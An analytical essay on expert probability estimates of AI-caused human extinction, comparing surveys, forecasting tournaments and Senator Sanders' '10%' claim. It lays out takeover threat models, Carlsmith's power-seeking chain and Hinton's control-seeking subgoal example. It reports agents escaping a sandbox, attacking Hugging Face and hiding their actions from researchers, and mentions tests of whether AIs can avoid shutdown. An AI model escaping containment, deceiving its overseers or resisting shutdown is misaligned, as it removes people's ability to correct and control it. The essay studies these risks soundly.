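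His own experience also made him pessimistic. His group at MIT spent years on mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to work out what happens inside an AI model, and he told the panel that he had decided to stop. Engineers "grow" the abilities of modern systems, as he put it, from a simple design and enormous amounts of data and computing power, rather than programming them step by step. He thinks people are much closer to building something they could lose control of than to understanding it.

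Krueger based his figure of more than 50% on about a dozen years in the field, not on a paper. He said progress in that time had consistently exceeded expectations. By his account, when people told him that AI would never manage some task, about half the time it did so within a year, and the other half it already could. This is a good reason to expect capable systems soon, but weaker evidence about whether they will be dangerous. To argue that they will be, he relied on the comparison with species that humans have driven extinct.

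Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher who was due to join Hinton and Tegmark at a Senate briefing that Sanders arranged in September, said in 2023 that there was roughly a 50% chance of AI making most important economic and social decisions by around 2040, according to Common Dreams. That is a forecast of how much power AI will have, and it could come true even if people handed over those decisions willingly and were glad they did.

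### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, now runs AMI Labs. He agrees with Hinton that any estimate is a wild guess, but he told people to regard AI doom as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as quoted by Axios. He ranks the two risks without giving a probability for either, though someone who put nuclear holocaust at 1% would have to put AI doom well below that. His ranking differs from the one-sentence statement of 2023, whose signatories put the two dangers side by side.

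LeCun has argued for his position in public for years, on roughly three grounds. He thinks language models lack the grasp of the physical world required for long-range planning, so making them bigger will not produce superintelligence. He thinks the wish to dominate evolved in social animals like humans and doesn't follow from intelligence, so engineers don't need to build it in. And he expects engineers to give AI systems safe objectives and improve the safeguards as they go, much as they made jet engines reliable.

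The first ground mostly concerns when superintelligence arrives, so it offers less lasting reassurance than it seems to. If today's designs cannot reach superintelligence, a different design might, and AMI Labs exists to develop one. A low estimate for the whole century needs one of the other two grounds.

Other sceptics, including Huang, decline to give a figure, so published lists of p(doom) may overstate how worried the field is. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert counts even moderate probabilities of mass extinction among "the most extreme views of risk". On that view, Hubinger's 10% is already far from the middle of the range of opinion.

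Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, is at the other end with 99.99%. He has long maintained that nobody could control a superintelligence indefinitely, and that unlimited time span accounts for much of his figure. If control had a 1% chance of failing permanently each year, the chance of failure would be 9.6% over ten years and would pass 99.99% after 917 years. Someone who assumed that annual risk could give Hubinger's figure for the next decade and Yampolskiy's for the long run.

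If Yampolskiy means the next few decades, his figure is much harder to defend. It leaves one chance in 10,000 for everything that could prove him wrong, including a technical breakthrough, a treaty that holds, or a mistake in his argument. An estimate of 0.01% is hard to defend for the same reason, because it requires just as much confidence in the opposite outcome.

### The figures side by side

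A dash in the table means that the speaker, or the press report of the figure, left the point open.

| Who and when | Figure | What would happen | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | – | – |
| Hinton, 2024, own view | Over 50% | "The existential threat" | – | – |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | – |
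| Hinton, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | – | – |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | – |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | – | – |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | – | – |
| Musk, undated | About 20% | "Doom" | – | – |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | – |
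| Tegmark, April 2026 | "A lot higher than 20%" | End of "civilization as we know it" | – | No regulation at all |
| Krueger, April 2026 | Over 50% | Asked about AI wiping out humanity | – | Nobody does anything |
| LeCun, undated | Far below nuclear holocaust | "Doom" | – | – |
| Yampolskiy, undated | 99.99% | "Doom" | – | – |

Only two people in the table, Hinton and Hubinger, gave both extinction as the event and a period to go with it.

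### The reasoning behind high and low estimates

People who give high figures mostly reason in the same way. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly everything, and may succeed soon. Nobody has a proven method of giving such systems the goals their makers intend, but competition pushes the companies to go ahead anyway. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, whom Common Dreams quotes, attributed this pressure to commercial incentives and to each developer's belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first.

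Hinton explains why a system with harmless instructions could still be dangerous. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview in which he imagined an AI told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that its makers wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live better. But it could still work out an intermediate aim, or subgoal, of taking control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

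Joseph Carlsmith, the philosopher whose definition of existential catastrophe came up earlier, turned a chain like this into a number. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened, with 2070 as the deadline:

1. People become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically with advanced skills, at a feasible cost (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
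3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That counts as an existential catastrophe (95%).

The chance of the whole chain is the product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

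Small disagreements about the steps multiply into large disagreements about the total. Someone who gave every step 90% would get 53%, close to Krueger's figure. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith on every step but the third, and gave that one 5%, would get 0.6%. The method is also biased toward low totals, because someone who is reluctant to give any step a high probability will get a low product however strong the case is.

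LeCun's doubts about language models apply to the first step. Those doubts were easier to defend in 2023 than they are now. Lambert lists OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, among the events that raised the stakes this year. LeCun could reply that his point still holds because mathematics is different from planning in the physical world, but fewer people now base their scepticism on what AI cannot do.

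A sceptic could also doubt that competition will prevent AI developers from slowing down. Ma reports that OpenAI and SpaceX have backed Anthropic's calls to slow development of the most advanced models. Hinton thinks this is better than nothing but still wants independent evaluators, working for the government, to test models.

LeCun and Hinton disagree most deeply about whether engineers will find safe objectives for AI in time by the usual trial and error. LeCun says engineers need not give AI a wish to dominate, and Hinton can accept this, because in his example the system seeks control only as a means of doing its job. But Hinton argues that if AI takes over there will be no second chance, whereas the makers of jet engines had many. LeCun's approach works if smaller failures come first and people learn from them.

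There has been at least one such failure. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for training and testing, and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hinton points out that their task was to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out how to cooperate and hid what they were doing from the researchers. OpenAI disclosed in September that some further hacks took place after it added extra safeguards, which counts against the sceptical view that the warning came early and humanity survived it easily.

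## What surveys and forecasting panels found

Krueger said that most experts put the risk at 10% or more, citing "multiple surveys" of "the people publishing in the top venues", according to Pekingnology's transcript. If he is right, the first premise of Sanders' argument has broad expert support and does not depend on Hinton's number, which has been questioned. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who fit Krueger's description several times since 2016, most extensively in October 2023.

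### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%.

Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction. The general version was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The version about control replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

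Almost everyone also answered a broader question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide a total probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
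| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The exact shares for the three extinction questions come from the journal version of the study (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The wording there is a chance "greater than 10%", but the chart in the earlier version counts answers of 10% or higher, and only that reading is consistent with a median of exactly 10%.

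Only the control version of the question produced a majority, and it was a slim one. With 661 answers, the margin of error was almost four percentage points, so the true share might well be under half. The general version got 47%.

Researchers who saw the control version gave higher answers than those who saw the general version. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. The answers are therefore inconsistent as a group, though no individual contradicted himself, since nobody saw both versions. The mention of lost control may have raised the answers by making a catastrophe easier to imagine, or people who saw the general version may have forgotten about loss of control and answered too low. Either way, Krueger's majority appears under only one wording, and a small change is enough to remove it.

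#### How a median of 5% fits with a mean near 15%

Suppose eleven researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is the total, 163, divided by eleven, or 14.8%. Five of the eleven researchers (45%) gave an answer of 10% or more.

The two most pessimistic researchers contribute two-thirds of the sum. If the most pessimistic one said 99% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 17.5% and the median would stay at 5%. The real answers are similarly spread out. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 replies to the general version and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

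The mean answer among AI researchers is therefore 16%, while the typical (median) researcher gives 5%. Someone who thought each researcher equally likely to be right, and had no other information, would adopt the mean as her own estimate, because the few very high answers might be correct. But Krueger made a claim about what most experts think, so the relevant figures are the median and the share of answers above 10%. A median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction, a misreading that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against.

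#### The 2022 round and the verdict on Krueger's claim

In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed authors from only two of the conferences and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. The 149 people who answered the general version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%, and the 162 who answered the control version gave a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%. The 2023 results were nearly the same. On the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, however, the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

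A median of 10% means that at least half of the respondents said 10% or more. Krueger can therefore cite two surveys in which half or slightly more of the researchers said 10% or more, provided he uses the control version both times. In every other version in either year, fewer than half did.

Other surveys from the period provide weaker support for Sanders' 10% figure. In a 2019 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance. In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but a respondent could agree with that and still put the chance well under 10%.

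Krueger's "most" is an overstatement. In 2023, nearly half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. The typical researcher put the chance at 5%, half the figure in Sanders' slogan.

### Who answered, and what they meant

Of the researchers invited, 85% did not reply, and those worried about AI might have been keener to take part. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this made much difference. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people quit when they came to the questions about extinction. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%.

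The last point is the most persuasive, since people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to answer a survey because of it. Grace also found a bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who earned their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities, with a median of 10%.

Her defence works better for the median than for the share who answered 10% or more. If 40% of non-respondents would have answered 10% or more to the general question, the share among all the researchers would be 41%. If 51% would have, it would be just over 50%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so we can't tell whether "most" experts would give an answer that high.

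Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that the questions encourage alarming answers. Grace replies that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. But the wording of a question can make a huge difference. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of low probabilities, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage.

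Grace doubts that AI researchers are that suggestible. If they were, the 5% would be worthless. She argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million, but felt obliged to give a whole number, would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had time to compare AI with other rare dangers, give similar or slightly higher figures. This seems to support her view, though some of them may have thought a lot about AI risk because it already worried them.

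The question covers both extinction and severe disempowerment, and some respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. The share of the 5% that refers to extinction is unknown and could be small.

#### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

Publishing at a leading conference shows that a person can do AI research, but not that they are skilled at forecasting or even familiar with the arguments about danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many specialists in machine learning had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% of the 111 people surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, which Hinton's carbon dioxide example illustrates.

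Surveys of people who know the arguments have the opposite problem, because many of them took up the subject out of worry. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the field of existential risk answered a poll before a meeting. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard. They answered before the talk began, on a question adapted from the general version of the AI Impacts question. The adapted question was about AI development that goes ahead "unimpeded", which may have raised their estimates, but most of the difference is probably due to who chose to attend.

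### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, tried to combine subject knowledge with forecasting skill in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This is the study Karger described to 80,000 Hours, which had separate questions on extinction and mass death. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-term predictions, and specialists in various dangers.

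Participants first made forecasts alone. Specialists and superforecasters then argued in separate teams, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers awarded prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Because a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, they scored the long-range answers partly by how well people predicted what other forecasters would say.

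The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. These were the median probabilities of AI causing that by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

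The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' but still well below 10%. Because the group of experts was small, its confidence interval extended to 10%. Both groups gave higher figures for a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median probability of this happening by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. An advocate could truthfully cite the experts' 12% figure, but only for an event that might leave seven billion people alive.

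The organisers had hoped that months of argument, with money at stake, would bring the groups' views closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this did not happen.

#### Why the two camps disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller, more intensive study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were concerned about AI to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

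The gap persisted through weeks of discussion, so ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't explain it. The two groups also differed little about whether very capable AI is coming. Both thought it highly likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change people's minds. The most useful was whether independent evaluators would discover that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

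The remaining disagreement was mostly a difference in outlook. The sceptics expected change to come slowly, people to adapt, and extinction to be very hard to bring about, so they wanted strong evidence before giving it more than a tiny probability. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than humanity was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise. No event in the next few years could settle which outlook is right.

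The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of such an outcome, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Part of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing, and someone who gives 0.12% for this century does not necessarily think that AI is safe.

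#### How the forecasts of AI progress have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced the tournament's first accuracy results in September 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so that July. Across this question and three tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the specialists 24.6%.

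This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about AI, but it doesn't establish that the specialists are right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament. A sceptic who already expected powerful AI by 2100 can also accept that it is arriving early without raising her estimate of the danger much, unless her confidence depended on people having decades to prepare.

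The AI researchers' record is no better. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve, without further human help, a long-standing problem in mathematics such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof doesn't quite meet the survey's condition, but it came 24 years ahead of the forecast. Mistakes of this kind suggest that any danger from very capable AI may arrive sooner than researchers thought, but they are weaker evidence about how large the danger will be.

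### Surveys and panels since 2025

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but Grace was still describing the new results as "coming soon" around the time the 2023 study appeared in a journal in October 2025. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and most respondents had been using ChatGPT for less than a year when they answered.

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots, the general version of the question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A person who asks a chatbot whether Sanders is right may therefore get his number back and mistake it for independent confirmation.

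Experts have also given chances above 10% to much smaller AI disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carry on as they are. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

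"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and a financial loss needn't kill anyone. These results support the claim that experts expect serious trouble soon, but don't support the claim that there is a 10% chance of human destruction.

#### The continuing expert panel

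The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. They answer new questions roughly every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. This mix avoids relying only on people who build AI or only on people who worry about it, but the experts include economists who may know little about how AI systems work.

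The panel's members disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge's proof met that description within about a year.

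In May and June 2026, the panel considered whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

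| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This 10% is recent and comes from a broad group of experts, but unlike Sanders' figure, it applies only if progress is rapid and refers to the death of a tenth of humanity. The figure for extinction by this route must therefore be lower. However, the 10% excludes a future in which people permanently lose control but survive, which the AI Impacts question would count.

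Combining the two estimates for 2100 requires a probability for the rapid scenario, which the panel did not give. Its 23% figure is the experts' estimate of the share of the panel that would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected its description of this figure after a reader objected. An expert who was certain that progress would land near the borderline might expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid without believing that the rapid scenario had a 23% chance of happening.

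As a rough illustration, someone who gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability and used the slow scenario's 2% for everything else would arrive at 3.8% overall. Someone who gave the rapid scenario 60% would arrive at 6.8%. Both figures are somewhat too low because the panel also had a scenario of moderate progress.

The evidence since then favours the higher weight. By the spring, the panel's experts had moved in that direction and expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They may still have been too cautious. In April and May, their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator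 METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. A person can, without contradiction, expect AI to do a great deal of good and also think it has a one in ten chance of killing hundreds of millions of people if progress is rapid.

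## How Sanders used the figures and how reliable they are

Hinton gave a range of 10 to 20%. Sanders took the lower end, treated it as a minimum and attributed it to experts in general. His exact words in May are uncertain, so the best evidence of what he changed comes from the panel a few days earlier, where he quoted his sources.

### What Sanders kept and what he left out

Sanders was cautious in using the lower end, by the standards of the people around him. Tegmark and Krueger both gave much higher figures, which he could have quoted if he had only wanted to frighten people.

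A 10% estimate is high by the standards of the wider field. The typical AI researcher says 5%, superforecasters in 2022 said less than 0.5%, and LeCun ranks the risk of AI doom far below that of nuclear war. Ten per cent is a minimum only among people who already broadly agree with Hinton, and Sanders did not tell his audience that anyone gives a lower figure.

Sanders also left out that Hinton's range covered a 30-year period, which makes the danger sound nearer than Hinton had said. He didn't mention that Hinton had called the number a guess, so it sounds firmer than Hinton had made it. He asked the panel about "rapid and uncontrolled development", a condition Hinton had not set. He also asked whether Hinton was exaggerating, which invites people to say whether the number is too high, but not whether anyone has grounds for giving one.

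Sanders introduced most of his authorities by their honours: the Nobel Prize winner, the Turing Award winner, the most cited living scientist. He relies on them because he can't vouch for the science himself. He told the Senate in February that he had failed physics in college, and he told the panel that the warnings were "not just Bernie Sanders talking". But these honours recognise research rather than skill at forecasting. LeCun, who disagrees with them, also has a Turing Award, so anyone who defers to laureates has to explain why they chose these ones.

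Most of the people Sanders quoted gave no number. In Pekingnology's transcript, he cites Andrew Yao's prediction that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said AI companies are "deadly serious" about building machines they may be unable to control. Both remarks are reasons to take the danger seriously, but a listener who hears them listed with Hinton's percentage could easily assume that everyone quoted endorses that figure.

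Sanders could have accurately said that Hinton guesses 10 to 20% over 30 years, while the typical AI researcher says 5%. Most people would still have found that alarming.

### How his wording changed

In 2025 Sanders was vaguer about the danger and more open about disagreement among experts. In Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI 'Doomsday Scenario' That Worries Top Experts*, the interviewer asked him whether leading AI experts shared his concern. "They're all different," Sanders said. He said that one he had just spoken to by phone did, but somebody he had talked to the day before did "not so much". He described a dispute about job losses, then a "doomsday scenario" in which AI controls people, and said very knowledgeable people in the industry had "some concern" about that scenario.

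By February 2026, Sanders had named Hinton among many experts who, he said, had told him of "a real chance that human beings could lose control to AI" (Congressional Record, 2026). In his Wall Street Journal op-ed, Sanders had Hinton warning of a "real chance" that AI would wipe out humanity, which is a different event. Hinton may well have said both, but readers of the op-ed and listeners to the speech would have different ideas of what he thinks likely. *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, a newspaper article by Sanders on his Senate website, raised the existential threat only as a question.

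After May, Sanders often argued without citing the percentage. In an August letter to the heads of AI companies, published by his Senate office, he relied on recent incidents and a warning from the companies' own scientists. In December he told the Senate that leading experts warn AI "could potentially wipe out all of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). He also acknowledged that the fears of "some of the leading experts" might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

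| Occasion | Whom he relied on | How likely | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, 2025 | An unnamed expert | "Some concern" | AI controls people |
| Wall Street Journal op-ed | Hinton | "A real chance" | AI wipes out humanity |
| Senate speech, February 2026 | Hinton and others | "A real chance" | People lose control to AI |
| Panel, April 2026 | Hinton | "10 to 20%" | AI wipes out humanity |
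| Posts and video, May 2026 | "Experts" | Even 10% | AI destroys humanity |
| Letter, August 2026 | Scientists at AI companies | "Real risk" | AI develops too fast to understand or control |
| Senate speech, December 2026 | "Leading experts" | "Could potentially" | AI wipes out humanity |

Using a percentage let Sanders say "even 10%" and argue that his conclusion holds at the lowest figure in Hinton's range, which he couldn't have done with a phrase like "a real chance". But a percentage also gives people reason to ask how anyone worked it out.

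### The case that such estimates are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of Sanders' argument. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously be high enough to make AI a top priority for society. But they deny that anyone has the evidence to support such an estimate.

They do not object to these forecasts as research or as a guide for companies' own decisions. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes the public a justification, and it cannot give one if the policy rests on a number the forecaster cannot explain. If the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they say, nobody would act on the number without asking for their evidence.

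One kind of evidence is a record of similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters of world politics have to use cases that are less similar. When people were asking whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock suggested looking at failed negotiations or at countries that withdraw from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can work in politics, but they think extinction by AI is so much further from any precedent that the method doesn't work there.

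With a good model, scientists can estimate the chance of an event they have never observed, such as an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how the frequency falls as the energy rises and extend the curve to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. This works because asteroid impacts are purely physical. The danger from AI depends on what engineers invent and how governments respond, and there is no accepted model of either. Carlsmith's chain of six steps is structured like a model, but the probability of each step is a judgement.

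The estimates therefore rest on judgement, and they vary enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

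#### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy is little help in settling such disagreements, because a track record reveals almost nothing about very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the honest forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would need about a trillion. The exaggeration affects only one event in a hundred and changes the score little even then, so luck on the other events hides it.

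The numbers are this large only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and would cancel out in the comparison. By a rough calculation for the logarithmic score, the comparison would then require about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A very large tournament might have a thousand questions. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore hard to detect, but not as hard as the essay suggests.

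No forecasting tournament can include a thousand questions that resemble extinction by AI. Someone who is good at estimating the chance of a coup or a bank failure might be bad at estimating this. The lack of comparable cases is the main reason the estimates are unreliable and hard to check.

#### Why the errors might run upwards

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Among those who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment to the cause. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members worry about AI.

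They mention in a note that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those less persuasive, and set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle rather than evidence about the forecasts. Others, including Tegmark, think a company should have to show that its product is safe before anyone has to prove that it's dangerous. He told the panel that an inspector who finds rats in a sandwich shop's kitchen can stop it from selling sandwiches, but couldn't stop the owner from selling superintelligence instead.

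People can also interpret the same probability very differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They prefer the blunt one-sentence statement of 2023, though they disagree with it. By their reasoning, Sanders' phrase "a real chance" was more honest than his 10% figure, which only made the claim look measured.

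### Why five similar figures are not five findings

Several experts give figures between 10% and 25%, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because they didn't all reach their figures independently. Hinton lowers his number because of what his colleagues think, and he has probably influenced some of those colleagues.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the same thing could happen in a formal tournament. The organisers of the 2022 tournament rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's answers, then published the medians. Anyone entering a second tournament with the same rules would have an incentive to start from those medians and change them only slightly. The answers would then move closer together even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

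A standard formula shows how much information this costs. Suppose *n* experts are equally reliable, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always make the same mistake. Averaging their estimates is then only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For five experts with a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5/3, or about 1.7. With the same correlation, the result for the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey is only about 2, because asking more people averages out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share.

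Nobody knows how correlated AI experts' views are, but the correlation is unlikely to be small, because they read the same papers, watch the same systems improve and hear the same few arguments. The panel was also less varied than it looked. Zeng mentioned that he, Tegmark and Xue had all been behind a statement that people should stop superintelligence.

The formula doesn't show whether a shared mistake makes estimates too high or too low, and it applies to sceptics too. The superforecasters had learned similar methods and argued with one another for months, so their agreement that the risk is tiny should be discounted in the same way.

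Experts can also agree because the evidence is good. One way to check is to look for something one expert knows that the others don't. Hubinger provides this when he writes that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which outsiders could only guess at, but his 10% estimate adds much less.

### Replies to the objection

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, objected that people who think nobody can estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would increase it either. He agreed that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to do some good if the risk is high as well.

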